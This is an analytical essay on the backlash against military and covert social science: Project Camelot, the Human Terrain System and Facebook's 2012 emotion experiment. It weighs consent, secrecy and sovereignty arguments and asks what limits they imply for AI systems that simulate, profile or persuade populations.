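# Lessons for AI from the backlash against military and covert uses of social science

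## The three projects and the ideas needed to compare them

Military and covert social science is research on human groups that serves armed forces, or that hides its sponsor, purpose or interventions from the people it affects. Several such projects have met a backlash, meaning organised public, political or professional opposition after a project is exposed. This section compares three American cases: Project Camelot, an Army study of revolution planned in 1964 and 1965; the Human Terrain System, which placed social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan from about 2006 to 2014; and an experiment on emotions that Facebook ran on its users in 2012. AI systems can now simulate, profile and persuade populations too, so the objections to these projects are a natural place to look for limits on AI. Whether those limits apply to AI depends on why people objected and, separately,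 on whether they were right.

### The three projects

The US Army paid the Special Operations Research Office (SORO), run by American University in Washington, D.C., to carry out Project Camelot. SORO's summary, reprinted in *The Rise and Fall of Project Camelot* (Horowitz, 1967), gave the aim as a model that could "predict and influence politically significant aspects of social change" in developing nations. *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007), an archival history, reports that the planners expected to spend four to six million dollars and had five Latin American countries in mind for close study. Chile was not one of them, but the project was exposed there after an anthropologist hid the Army's sponsorship while sounding out Chilean scholars. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled Camelot on 8 July 1965, before the main research had begun.

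The Army also paid for the Human Terrain System, whose teams gathered information about Iraqi and Afghan civilians for American commanders. The programme was part of counterinsurgency, the military and civil effort to defeat armed revolt. The Army did not hide the programme's existence. Press coverage in the autumn of 2007 drew attention to the anthropologists working in it, and the Executive Board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) declared it "an unacceptable application of anthropological expertise". The Army continued the programme for seven more years, spending at least $726 million between 2007 and 2014, as Vanden Brook reported in *Army Kills Controversial Social Science Program*. When it closed the programme, it told journalists that troops in the field no longer needed the teams. Inside Higher Ed noted that this explanation did not mention ethics. The closure was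 only partial, since in March 2016 Army Times (2016) found nine people still at work as the Global Cultural Knowledge Network, with a budget of about $1.2 million a year.

Facebook ran its experiment on its own users for its own purposes. For one week in January 2012, its software left some posts with positive or negative words out of people's News Feeds, the stream of friends' posts that each user sees. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion*, reported on 689,003 people and found slight shifts in the wording of their own posts. The researchers made the experiment public themselves by publishing it in a leading journal, *PNAS*, in June 2014. Critics complained mainly that users had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics, according to *Emotional Contagion*,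 a section of Matthew Salganik's textbook on digital research, *Bit by Bit*. The experiment had ended two years earlier, so it could not be cancelled. The journal kept the paper and printed an "expression of concern" beside it.

### What social science offered, and what a language model adds

Governments began regularly hiring scientists for such work in the Second World War. *Project Camelot* (Sztankai, 2024) traces the practice to British researchers who worked with air force officers to turn radar and fighter planes into a functioning air defence. By 1945 Britain, Canada and the United States employed about 700 scientists in "operations research", the analysis of how military operations perform. Psychologists studied the enemy's state of mind and planned propaganda, and they continued to work in military research after the war.

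Prediction was one thing they and other social scientists offered, and Camelot was the most ambitious attempt at it. Its planners borrowed a theory from the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who separated the preconditions of a revolution (deep causes, such as divisions within a society) from its precipitants (the events that set off violence). As Rohde describes the design, SORO would build a model from existing research, test it on twenty-one internal conflicts since 1940, refine it on five living societies that looked prone to revolt, and try it on a final country. A working model would have given the Army early warning of revolutions and a set of tested measures for averting them. Nobody knew whether this was possible, and the project was formally a feasibility study.

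Survey researchers put the same questions to a sample of people and infer from the answers what the whole population thinks. Governments most wanted this knowledge about places where they were fighting. In the years after Camelot, the Defense Department's Project Agile studied the motives of Vietnamese insurgents and the attitudes of villagers, as Ellen Herman recounts in *Project Camelot and the Career of Cold War Psychology* (1998). Persuasion research goes further by studying which messages change what people think or do. SORO's staff studied the psychological weak points of foreign populations and how the Army might exploit them. Facebook's experiment applied a similar logic in a commercial setting, with the advantage that the company could randomly alter what people saw and measure the effect in the words they wrote.

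Most of this work was slow and expensive because people had to do it. Camelot's planners budgeted 140 professional years of labour. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write and converse, removes much of that cost.

Text is the clearest case. In August 2025, *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reported that the US military was interested in machine-learning tools for overseas propaganda campaigns. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had broken up a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change an audience's beliefs or behaviour, often from a concealed source. The operators had used ChatGPT to support false journalists and a sham think tank. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) presented the episode as the latest sign of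 how easily states can now spread polished propaganda on a mass scale. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they change public opinion.

Language models can also stand in for survey respondents. A simulated population is a set of computer agents meant to answer or behave as a real group would. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes focus groups offered to political campaigns, made up of hundreds or perhaps thousands of simulated voters with chosen ages, religions and regions. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*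 reports that they also tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost unanimous.

The larger change may be that a model can hold a very large number of conversations at once and fit each reply to what the other person has just written. Camelot's planners had no tool that could do this. A leaflet is the same for every reader, and a canvasser can talk to only one household at a time.

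### Consent and ethics review

Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a person who knows who the researchers are, what they will do and what the work is for, and who can refuse. American rules on informed consent draw heavily on the Belmont Report of 18 April 1979, written by a national commission on research ethics that Congress created through the National Research Act of 1974. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the full text on its *Read the Belmont Report* page. The report sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are not. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing possible benefits against possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

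The commissioners derived consent from respect for persons and divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Under information, they listed what research codes generally require a researcher to disclose: the procedures, their purposes, the risks, the expected benefits, and the right to ask questions and withdraw. The list omits the sponsor's name, and the closest item, the person responsible for the research, appears only among additions that others had proposed. The definition of consent above includes the sponsor's name because Camelot's hidden sponsor was what first outraged Chilean scholars.

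The commissioners accepted that some studies fail if the subjects know everything. They allowed researchers to withhold information only if the research truly requires it, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to inform people afterwards where appropriate.

Community consent is agreement given for a group by a body or procedure that its members recognise. It has little place in the Belmont Report. The report counts risks to families and social groups, but its consent rules apply to individuals, or to someone acting for an individual who cannot decide. This is a problem for research on whole populations, because a villager who agrees to talk about the village may expose neighbours who never agreed to take part.

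An ethics review board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB. IRBs already existed in 1979, when the government published the Belmont Report, partly to give their members principles for judging research. In 1981 HHS and the Food and Drug Administration revised their regulations with the report as background. According to HHS's history of the Common Rule, fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted this shared text in 1991. Health Information & the Law summarises its requirements: institutions must submit their proposals to an IRB, obtain informed consent and give assurances that they comply.

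The Common Rule binds federally funded research and institutions that adopt it. The Defense Department has signed it, and the Central Intelligence Agency follows it under an executive order. Facebook, a private company, did not have to follow it, as the editor-in-chief of *PNAS* noted in the journal's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). The rule is also limited by its definition of "research", a word the commissioners reserved for activity designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. The revised rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), excludes authorised operations in support of intelligence, defence and national security from the definition. Each agency decides which of its activities qualify, according to UNC's guide, *Final (Revised) Common Rule*. An army that interviews villagers to plan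 a patrol can therefore fall outside a rule that would cover a professor asking the same questions with a federal grant.

The commissioners also declined, in a footnote, to make policy on "social experimentation", because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research. They left the matter to a successor body.

### Timeline, 1964 to 2026

The order of events affects how to judge the people involved. SORO's staff worked more than two decades before the Common Rule, while the Human Terrain System began about fifteen years after it.

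| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 December 1964 | SORO releases a summary of Project Camelot to scholars. |
| 8 July 1965 | McNamara cancels Camelot. |
| July 1966 | SORO becomes the Center for Research in Social Systems. |
| 12 July 1974 | The National Research Act becomes law. |
| 18 April 1979 | The national commission issues the Belmont Report. |
| 1981 | HHS and the Food and Drug Administration revise their rules on human subjects. |
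| 1991 | Fifteen federal departments and agencies publish the Common Rule. |
| November 2005 | The American Anthropological Association sets up a commission on work with security agencies. |
| Late 2006 | The first Human Terrain Team deploys. |
| 31 October 2007 | The association's Executive Board disapproves of the Human Terrain System. |
| 14 April 2008 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates announces Minerva, a programme of university research on conflict. |
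| 11–18 January 2012 | Facebook runs its emotion experiment. |
| June 2014 | *PNAS* publishes the results. |
| July 2014 | *PNAS* prints its expression of concern. |
| 30 September 2014 | The Human Terrain System ends, by the Army's account. |
| March 2016 | Army Times reports that part of it survives under another name. |
| January 2017 | Federal departments revise the Common Rule. |
| April 2025 | Moderators of a Reddit forum reveal that university researchers secretly posted AI-written comments there. |
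| August 2025 | Biddle reports the Pentagon's interest in AI propaganda. |
| August 2026 | Karpas describes simulated focus groups for election campaigns. |
| September 2026 | Pew publishes its tests of simulated survey respondents. |
| October 2026 | OpenAI announces the end of the Russian and Iranian operations. |

### Two senses of legitimacy

Calling a project illegitimate can mean that the people it affects do not accept it (the descriptive sense) or that its makers are not entitled to carry it out (the normative sense). Surveys, protests and votes are direct evidence of whether people accept a project. Showing that its makers are entitled to carry it out requires a moral argument, and acceptance is at most one part of that argument.

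A study can escape outcry without being accepted. Facebook's experiment met no outcry in January 2012, but its users did not know about it and so could not have accepted it. Quiet after a scandal is also ambiguous. Bit by Bit reports that some observers argue companies kept running such experiments after 2014 and merely stopped talking about them.

The Human Terrain System shows the opposite difficulty. Adam Silverman, who served with it in Iraq, wrote in 2009 that the job was to represent the local population to commanders and to press for nonlethal options. In 2007, the association's board had already objected that people in a war zone could not freely refuse to talk and that commanders might use what they said to choose targets. Both are claims about entitlement, and neither is evidence of whether Iraqis accepted the teams.

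### The inference to test

An argument from these cases to a limit on AI has four steps:

1. People revolted against the project.
2. The revolt tracked a real wrong.
3. AI systems that model or influence populations share the feature that was wrong.
4. So the same limit should apply to those systems.

Each step can fail, beginning with the seemingly simple claim that people revolted. American anthropologists' condemnation of the Human Terrain System is good evidence about their profession but poor evidence about the Afghans and Iraqis whom the teams studied.

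People can also revolt against a project for reasons other than the wrong it did. In *A Year After Camelot*, written for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, a reporter concluded that jealousies among the Chileans involved did as much as foreign intervention to bring about the denunciation of Camelot. This is one observer's judgement, and it does not excuse the lie about the sponsor. But if it is even partly right, the intensity of the protest is a poor measure of how serious the offence was.

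The anthropologists objected that the presence of armed soldiers undermined consent to the interviews. That objection does not apply to a campaign that questions a thousand voters simulated by AI, because no real person is interviewed. Other objections may still apply, since Pew's results suggest that the simulation would misrepresent some groups of real voters more than others.

Two activities can share a feature without needing the same limit. Suppose a psychologist wants to learn whether readers can recognise AI-written propaganda. The study works only if the psychologist hides which articles a machine wrote, and a hostile government running an influence operation hides the same thing. The Belmont conditions allow the psychologist to hide this if the undisclosed risk is minimal and the readers learn the truth afterwards. A flat ban on undisclosed AI text would stop the study as well as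 the propaganda.

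## Who may study a population: Project Camelot

A psychologist who hides which articles a machine wrote can undo most of the harm by telling readers afterwards. Some of the scholars and politicians who fought Project Camelot thought honesty would have fixed nothing, because they objected to the research itself as well as to the lie about who was paying. A foreign army wanted to learn how revolts begin in countries like theirs so that it could do something about them. If that objection is sound, it also applies to an honest project.

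### What the Army was buying

*Project Camelot and Military Sponsorship of Social Science Research* (Hunt, 2007) traces SORO to 1956, when the Army set it up to write handbooks and training materials for troops going overseas. After the Kennedy administration gave the Army a counterinsurgency mission, SORO's staff also began studying insurrection and guerrilla warfare. Their director was a psychologist, Theodore Vallance. To run Camelot, SORO hired Rex Hopper, a Brooklyn College sociologist who had gone to Latin America as a missionary in the 1920s and had studied its revolutions since the 1930s.

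SORO listed three objectives in the circular it sent to scholars in December 1964, which is reprinted in full in *Project Camelot and Chile*. The staff would devise ways to assess a society's potential for internal war. They would also identify, with more confidence than anyone then had, what a government could do to relieve the conditions behind it, and find out whether it was feasible to specify an information system for both tasks. The work was to take three to four years, with a field office in Latin America.

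The planners set aside the first year for what they called an analytical model, a set of "social variables" thought to bear on conflict. An army that wants early warning has to measure Eckstein's preconditions, because once a precipitant occurs, such as the formation of an insurgent group, the army may have little time to act.

The staff next planned to compare the twenty-one past conflicts, from Argentina's revolution of 1943 to Turkey's military coup of 1960, to weigh each variable and discard hypotheses that failed. The five field studies would take up the last two years. By February 1965 the likely sites were Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela, although SORO was considering replacing two of them with countries in Africa and Asia. The planners expected to produce at least forty reports by July 1968.

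This was a weak design for prediction. All twenty-one cases, as Rohde describes them, were internal wars, so the comparison included no peaceful societies and could not show which preconditions are also common where nobody revolts. A final test on the single country reserved for it could show only that the model had worked once. Some of the people involved had modest hopes. An official who briefed a State Department scientist said that predicting even half of the causes would put them "half way down the road".

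SORO described Camelot's purpose differently to the Army and to Congress. In an internal Task Statement, the staff told the Army that Camelot would help it plan advisory and assistance missions in poorer countries. Vallance told Congress that the name stood for "a stable society with domestic tranquility and peace and justice for all". Both descriptions may have been sincere. Many of the scholars who joined believed they were giving the Army an alternative to shooting people.

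### How the plan reached Chile's parliament

Camelot was unclassified, and Hopper invited dozens of American scholars and a few foreign ones to take part. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching in Santiago, refused his invitation in writing. He told Hopper that he found the proposal heavily weighted towards military intervention and considered it "an insult against Latin America". He added that the Army's money was not his reason for refusing.

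Hugo Nutini, a Chilean-born anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had pressed Hopper for a part in the project. Hopper had SORO pay him a small fee to find out whether Chilean scholars might cooperate, and insisted that he not act as a member of the team. Nutini behaved like a recruiter anyway. By the State Department's count, he may have approached 150 or more officials and academics, including four government ministers. He told them that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, was paying, and that the eminent sociologists Robert Merton and Seymour Lipset were taking part. The rector of the Catholic University in Santiago later complained that someone had carefully removed every reference to the Army from the design that Nutini handed out. Nobody has established why Nutini lied. Rohde guesses that he wanted the prestige of famous names or foresaw the reaction to the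 real sponsor.

On 22 or 23 April 1965 (accounts differ), Nutini presented the project to a small gathering at the University of Chile. Galtung had already explained the project to a colleague, Edmundo Fuenzalida, who was there. Fuenzalida asked Nutini who was sponsoring the work and what it was for, then took the December circular from his briefcase and read out a Spanish translation.

For more than a month the affair stayed among academics. About 1 June, Galtung and others told the finance minister, who was also a university dean, about the project. Raúl Urzúa, head of sociology at the Catholic University, gave his copy of the hundred-page plan to the editor of the Communist daily *El Siglo*, which seems to have run its first story on 12 June, according to Lewis Diuguid's report for the Alicia Patterson Foundation. Left-wing and right-wing newspapers were soon writing of a "Pentagon plot",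 and the Chamber of Deputies opened an investigation. The American ambassador, Ralph Dungan, had learned of the project from the Chilean press. On 14 June he sent Washington an angry cable demanding to know what it was, and he continued to cable daily.

Much of what Chileans then heard was untrue. Jorge Montes, a Communist deputy, told the Chamber that the United States was already carrying out espionage under Camelot's name in nine countries, including Chile. In fact SORO had collected no data anywhere, and Chile was not on its February list. The mistake about Chile was understandable, though, because SORO's circular pointed to Latin America without naming countries, and Nutini acted as if Chile were included. Galtung argued in *Después del proyecto Camelot*, his analysis of the affair, that Chileans had a right to object whether or not Chile was on the list, because people may protest against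 what is planned for neighbours they identify with.

The revolt was also narrower than the headlines made it seem. When the Chilean sociologist Eduardo Hamuy polled the public in August 1965, at the height of the controversy, only 16 per cent had heard of Camelot. They were the best-educated 16 per cent, and all of them denounced it. The poll therefore shows that Camelot had no legitimacy, in the descriptive sense, among educated Chileans. It doesn't show whether the other 84 per cent would have accepted the project, because they had never heard of it.

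### Why Washington cancelled it

Rohde uses Eckstein's own terms to explain Camelot's end. The uproar in Chile was the precipitant, and the precondition was a long quarrel between the State Department and the Pentagon over who ran foreign policy. In 1965 the Defense Department had more than $20 million for social research, while the State Department's research bureau had $125,000. The State Department's representative on Camelot's planning group had no power to stop anything.

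In May 1965 State Department officials learned that SORO planned to include the French-Canadian separatist movement in Camelot, and they warned the Army that Canadians would see the study as American interference. The Army dropped the movement from the project on 8 June, days before Dungan's first cable. When the cable arrived, Allan Evans, a senior official in the department's research bureau, told colleagues that Chile had given them grounds for "direct action against danger we suspected but were unable to prove".

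For two weeks the Pentagon resisted, replying truthfully that it had no plans for research in Chile and that the State Department had known about the project. Then someone, almost certainly at State, leaked the story to the American press. Senator Eugene McCarthy demanded an inquiry into the two departments. On 8 July, hours before a congressional inquiry was due to open, McNamara announced that he was cancelling Camelot. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, promptly telephoned McCarthy to arrange a private meeting.

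Rohde concludes that the turf war between the State and Defense departments killed the project and that the project's intellectual faults had little to do with it. Her evidence from the departments' own files is strong. But State had been powerless until Chileans protested, so the protest was necessary for the cancellation. The files do rule out reading the cancellation as a finding that the Chileans were right. McNamara made no such finding, and the Army soon continued much of the research in smaller pieces.

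### What American scholars made of it

Many American social scientists were angry that the government had cancelled Camelot. Alfred de Grazia, a political scientist who edited *American Behavioral Scientist*, blamed Galtung for stirring up the Communist press. He asked whether the Army could send men to be killed but not help anyone prevent the killing through "preventive understanding". The sociologist William Goode called Camelot "intellectually the most significant research project under way during the past decade". He had turned down a place on its staff, apparently because he would have preferred to direct it. Gabriel Almond, a leading political scientist, told a Senate committee that it was a "straightforward basic study" of social systems and their stability.

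Jessie Bernard, a sociologist who had worked on the project, made the most considered defence of it. She wrote that the planners broadly agreed the problems called for political rather than military solutions, and that they wanted to know whether people could achieve by other means what they sought through violence. She also pointed out that published knowledge serves everyone, since a study that shows how to bring about a social condition also shows how to prevent it.

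Outright condemnation was rare. Rohde found two American scholars who came close to attacking Camelot in print as a cover for intelligence work: Dale Johnson, whose own research in Chile the deputies had denounced as espionage, and the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins. In August 1966, five specialists on Latin America published a joint letter calling the project scientifically and ethically irresponsible. No American professional association condemned it. At a joint meeting of anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists in December 1965, an audience member suggested that military sponsorship might raise ethical problems and "was demolished by the panel". That account comes from SORO's staff newsletter, which had an interest in the outcome, but it fits the other evidence. Much of the profession's anger went instead to the State Department, which had gained a say over research abroad.

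The historian Mark Solovey argued that Camelot's public failure set off an "epistemological revolution", in which scholars began to doubt that social science could be free of politics. Rohde disputes this for the mid-1960s, and the letters and hearings she cites support her. Even harsh critics could have other objections. The sociologist Robert Nisbet thought that no scientific project since King Canute's dealings with the tides had been so badly conceived, designed or carried out. His objection was to incompetence, so it would not apply to a competently run version of the project.

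Nutini's lie made the project easier to defend, because sympathisers could blame the scandal on one man, but there is some evidence against that reading. Galtung quotes Myron and Penina Glazer, two American researchers just back from Chile, who met a Camelot team at Princeton in October 1964 and warned that Latin Americans would not willingly collaborate on a Pentagon study of revolution. One participant's reply implied that clever researchers could solve the problem by hiding the source of the money. One remark does not amount to a policy, but it shows that the idea of concealment had come up six months before Nutini's lunch. Hunt, following the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, attributes the general quiet partly to the government contracts that many of the field's leading figures held. These contracts may explain why some people said nothing, but they do not show that those people privately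 thought Camelot wrong.

The five specialists had offered seven arguments against Camelot. Galtung agreed with all seven, then asked whether the project would still be objectionable if only six held, or five, or four. He wanted to separate the essential arguments from the incidental ones.

### The sovereignty argument

Taken together, Galtung and the Chilean deputies made an argument with three premises:

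1. A foreign army pays for research into revolt so that it, or governments it supports, can act on the results.
2. A people has a claim against a foreign power studying it for that purpose.
3. Honesty about the sponsor does not remove the claim.

If all three are true, Camelot would have wronged the peoples it set out to study, whatever Nutini said about the money.

The circular and the Task Statement are good evidence for the first premise. Defenders could answer that the research was meant to relieve grievances, and that nobody is wronged when a government learns to remove the causes of a revolt. Galtung replied by looking at the design. He thought that sponsorship, secrecy and intention were all unreliable tests of whether research is political. Judging research by its sponsor means condemning some work by association and excusing slanted work that private bodies pay for. He asked what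 picture of Latin America the design assumed. One observer might see friendly, imperfect democracies threatened by insurgents whom Havana or Moscow had inspired. Another might see puppet governments, with popular revolt as the only hope. Galtung said that serious scholars would use both pictures, since each fitted some countries. Camelot's planners used the first. They could have added a study of how oligarchies exploit the poor, but Galtung could not imagine them keeping the contract if they had asked how to help a friendly insurgency against a dictator.

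Andrés Aylwin, who led the deputies' investigation, told the Chamber that Camelot's planners were interested in unemployment and hunger only so far as these might cause a rebellion. Galtung added that nothing in the project's many documents ruled out using the findings to ease discontent just enough to keep a military junta in power.

This also answers part of Bernard's case. Anyone can read published findings, but the US Army can do far more with them than a poor country's opposition can. The sponsors had also reserved a right to keep some reports secret. Even if her claim about the staff's motives is entirely true, it doesn't affect the premise, which is about what the Army was paying for.

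The second premise is the hardest to defend. Aylwin compared a nation to a household, which no outsider may investigate without the consent of its head. Taken literally, this rule would shut out foreign journalists, historians and most embassies, and it would leave the decision to whoever is in power. Galtung called the comparison paternalistic and warned that a government may invoke national dignity to protect its own monopoly on information.

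A narrower claim holds despite these objections. People are entitled to settle among themselves who governs them, and an outside army that prepares to influence the result intrudes on that right, even if it uses surveys and welfare programmes. To test whether Americans accepted this, Galtung asked them to imagine that in early 1953 or early 1956 the Soviet defence ministry had sent sociologists to study unrest in Hungary, Poland and East Germany, so that the Soviet army could better help friendly governments deal with insurgency. Most Americans would have called that manipulation. The comparison depends on the two cases being alike, and Galtung acknowledged that someone who thought American aims good and Soviet aims bad could reject it. He replied that the people whose politics were at stake, those in the countries Camelot meant to study, did not generally share this confidence in American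 aims.

De Grazia's question still matters here. If such research could avert a civil war, the people it saved might be glad of it. That benefit might outweigh the claim, but someone would have to show this for a particular country and danger. Camelot's planners had no working model, and they had not asked the countries on their list.

For the third premise, Galtung imagined the Army launching Camelot openly. He granted that this would have been honest, since scholars who shared its outlook could have joined and the others could have stayed away, but the outside power would still have been managing another country's politics. Urzúa's conduct supports Galtung. Urzúa had the full plan, and one of the reasons he later gave the deputies was its content, since a Chilean could hardly join a political project in which a foreign country was intervening. But Galtung often heard Latin Americans say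 that they preferred military intervention to this kind of manipulation, because with soldiers they at least knew what was happening. They did mind concealment, so honesty would have removed part of their grievance, though not the part that Urzúa described.

### Scientific colonialism

Galtung's second complaint was about what he called scientific colonialism. Under political colonialism, decisions about a country are made abroad, and under economic colonialism, so are its important transactions. By analogy, scientific colonialism is the process by which the centre of gravity for acquiring knowledge about a nation moves outside it. Foreign researchers assume an unlimited right to the country's data, which they take home and turn into books and articles, much as a factory abroad turns cheap ore into expensive goods. Promising local scholars leave on scholarships and stay away for their best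 years. Eventually, intellectuals abroad may know more about the country than its own people do.

Diuguid found cases in Santiago that fit the description. A well-known American professor had finished a study there with the help of a UN agency but refused to leave his results behind, and they had still not arrived a year after Camelot. Another grantee had taken his data home, published nothing and become an international investment counsellor.

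The analogy with ore is flawed because a country that exports data still has the data. Galtung admitted that both sides may gain, but he said that the richer side usually gains more and that power depends on relative position. His argument is persuasive when the knowledge could help one country control another. It is much weaker for research on a subject like folk music, though Galtung said that scientific colonialism can occur even where the subject is politically harmless. In such cases, his complaint is about how research is distributed across the world. That gives foundations a reason to change what they fund, but it does not show that any one study wrongs the people in it.

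Galtung proposed two remedies. Local researchers should share in every stage of a large project, from the first design to the authorship of the final text, and scholars from poorer countries should study rich countries. In Camelot's case, mixed teams of North and Latin Americans would also have investigated the conditions under which the United States intervenes militarily and the chances of violent change in American society. Galtung thought the second remedy far more important, but he reported that colleagues in developing countries showed little interest in it because they wanted to spend scarce money on their own problems.

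### Changing one thing at a time

If Nutini had told the truth, Chilean scholars could not have complained of deception, but the sovereignty argument would still have applied. Some scholars might have joined the project. Galtung suspected that several were tempted by the salaries, which Montes put at $2,000 a month. The planned study of French Canada partly tests whether honesty would have been enough, because State Department officials foresaw trouble over it before anyone had lied to Canadians. They were worried about diplomatic relations, however, so their warning shows that an honest Camelot could be unwelcome, but not whether it would be wrong.

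Next, suppose the National Science Foundation really had been paying. Donald Fraser, a congressman who questioned Vallance on the day of the cancellation, thought the military should not be the main source of such research, and he blamed the government for having nobody else to do it. A civilian sponsor would have satisfied him, but it would have satisfied the Chileans only if it changed the project. If the questions stayed the same and the same Army officers were waiting for the answers, the first premise would still hold in substance. It would begin to fail if the civilian sponsor had let Latin American scholars help choose the questions and had paid for work on repression as well as revolt.

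A third possibility is that the Chilean government had agreed. Galtung thought that a government doing research abroad should obtain the consent of both the host government and the individuals it studies. For private researchers in open societies, he thought the consent of the people and organisations concerned should be enough. Official agreement would answer Aylwin's complaint, but any government has a stake in research about revolt against governments. The dictators whom Galtung worried about would have agreed gladly. Chile in 1965 had an elected president and a Chamber willing to investigate, so its agreement would have come much closer to community consent than theirs. Even then, a public decision by the Chamber would count for more than a minister's private approval, because the opposition could have spoken against it.

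Finally, if the Chilean army had paid for Camelot, the sovereignty argument would not apply, because no foreign power would be involved, but Galtung's objection to one-sided design still would. Something close to this happened in 1966, when Hamuy surveyed Chileans for a new private company. The government was then promising a "firm hand" against its opponents, and many of his questions concerned that policy. *El Siglo* called the survey the national Camelot. The Communists said that the company was a front for the government, which wanted to know how well the public was receiving the policy, and that the questions were loaded in the government's favor. Hamuy denied that the government had provided any money. Whether or not it had, the dispute was among Chileans, about what a state may learn from its own citizens in order to handle them.

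## Secrecy: hidden sponsors, purposes and interventions

Chile's Communists accused Eduardo Hamuy of hiding who paid for his 1966 survey and what the government wanted from it. The survey itself was open, since everyone who answered it knew they were being surveyed. When people call a project secret, they may mean that its makers hid the sponsor, the purpose or the intervention itself, and makers often hide only one of these.

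Nutini lied about Camelot's sponsor but openly recruited for a study. SORO had already sent scholars the circular in *Project Camelot and Chile*, which stated the aim of predicting and influencing social change. Facebook's users, by contrast, knew which company ran the News Feed but not that it was experimenting on them.

Samuel Lothrop, a Harvard archaeologist, hid both his sponsor and his purpose. From December 1940 he worked for the FBI in Lima, tracking trade and Peruvian politics while pretending to do archaeology. *Anthropologists as Spies*, an article in The Nation by the anthropologist David Price, draws on Lothrop's FBI file. In one report Lothrop worried that somebody would ask why an archaeologist "spends most of his time in towns asking questions".

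Secrecy sometimes extended to the researchers themselves. During the Cold War the CIA paid for anthropological research through fronts such as the Human Ecology Fund, and some anthropologists took the money without knowing its source. They could mislead the people they studied even while answering questions about their sponsor sincerely. In the early 1950s the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (AAA) let the CIA help compile a directory of the association's members, including their regions and languages, and keep a copy without telling them.

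These differences matter for consent because people misled about the sponsor can still refuse to take part, though they decide on false information, while people who do not know that anything is happening cannot refuse. Naming the sponsor does not help people who are unaware, and, as Galtung argued about Camelot, it may not make an objectionable purpose any better.

### Boas and the scientists who spied

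American anthropologists have argued about secret research since 20 December 1919, when *The Nation* printed a letter from Franz Boas, the founder of academic anthropology in the United States. Boas accused four unnamed anthropologists of spying in Central America during the First World War while posing as researchers. Price identifies them as Lothrop, Sylvanus Morley, Herbert Spinden and John Mason. American anthropologists wrote their strictest rule against secret research into the American Anthropological Association's *Principles of Professional Responsibility* (1971).

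*The Censure of Franz Boas* (Baker 1995) reprints much of the letter. Boas accepted that a soldier lives by a different moral code, but he held that the essence of a scientist's life is "the service of truth", so anyone who used science as cover for spying had stopped being a scientist. He also wrote that because of the four men, "every nation will look with distrust upon the visiting foreign investigator", including the honest one.

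Ten days later the AAA's governing council censured Boas. Three of the four accused men voted for the motion. The fourth, Mason, did not, and later wrote Boas an apologetic letter saying he had spied out of patriotism. According to Price, the council cared less about whether the charge was accurate than about the danger that publicity would make fieldwork harder for others.

The vote is poor evidence of what anthropologists thought about spying, because members may have had other motives. Boas had opposed the war and called President Wilson a hypocrite in the same letter. His students had also taken control of the association from rivals at Harvard and in Washington, and the meeting took place at Harvard. The charge was true of Lothrop at least, since his FBI file records "highly commendable" work for Naval Intelligence during that war. Members of the American Anthropological Association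 rescinded the censure in 2005 with *Uncensoring Franz Boas*. When Hill reviewed the association's handling of misconduct in the 1980s in *The Committee on Ethics*, he knew of only one definite sanction of a member, the censure of Boas.

### CIA money and the 1967 statement

After Camelot, the AAA asked Ralph Beals, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, to investigate government research. *Secret Role for Scientists Is Deplored*, a 1966 press report, says he called it "perfectly acceptable" for the government to hire anthropologists for information about cultures, provided they disclosed the sponsor and even the purpose. He warned that some anthropologists were acting as intelligence agents, knowingly or not.

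Early in 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA had secretly funded the country's main student organisation through private foundations, and journalists soon traced the agency's money to other groups. The disclosures made Beals's earlier warning harder to dismiss. The American Political Science Association's *Ethical Problems of Academic Political Scientists* (1968) lists the disclosure of financial support among the questions the association put to a committee on professional ethics.

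In March 1967 the AAA's fellows adopted a statement declaring that "constraint, deception, and secrecy have no place in science". They told anthropologists to refuse support from organisations that permitted concealed sponsorship, and to be especially careful with foundations that did not publish their funding sources. This was sensible advice, because researchers might otherwise work for the CIA without knowing it.

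The statement had gaps, however. Anthropologists had to reveal their sponsor and objectives only "when queried", so a villager who did not think to ask might never find out. The fellows told universities, without exception, not to lend themselves to clandestine activities. They also told universities to refuse anthropology contracts unrelated to teaching, research and public service, except "in the event of a declaration of war by the Congress". This exception did not cover Vietnam, because Congress had not declared war since 1942, but it shows that in 1967 the fellows still thought a sufficiently serious war could change what a university might do. They also opposed government policing, and criticised the State Department's new review of foreign research as potential censorship.

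### The Thailand affair

On 30 March 1970 the antiwar Student Mobilization Committee gave the AAA's ethics committee copies of papers from a California anthropologist's files. The papers concerned American social scientists and counterinsurgency in Thailand. Eric Wolf, who chaired the ethics committee, and Joseph Jorgensen, a member, described them that November in *Anthropology on the Warpath in Thailand*. They regretted how the students had obtained the papers but thought the material too important to ignore.

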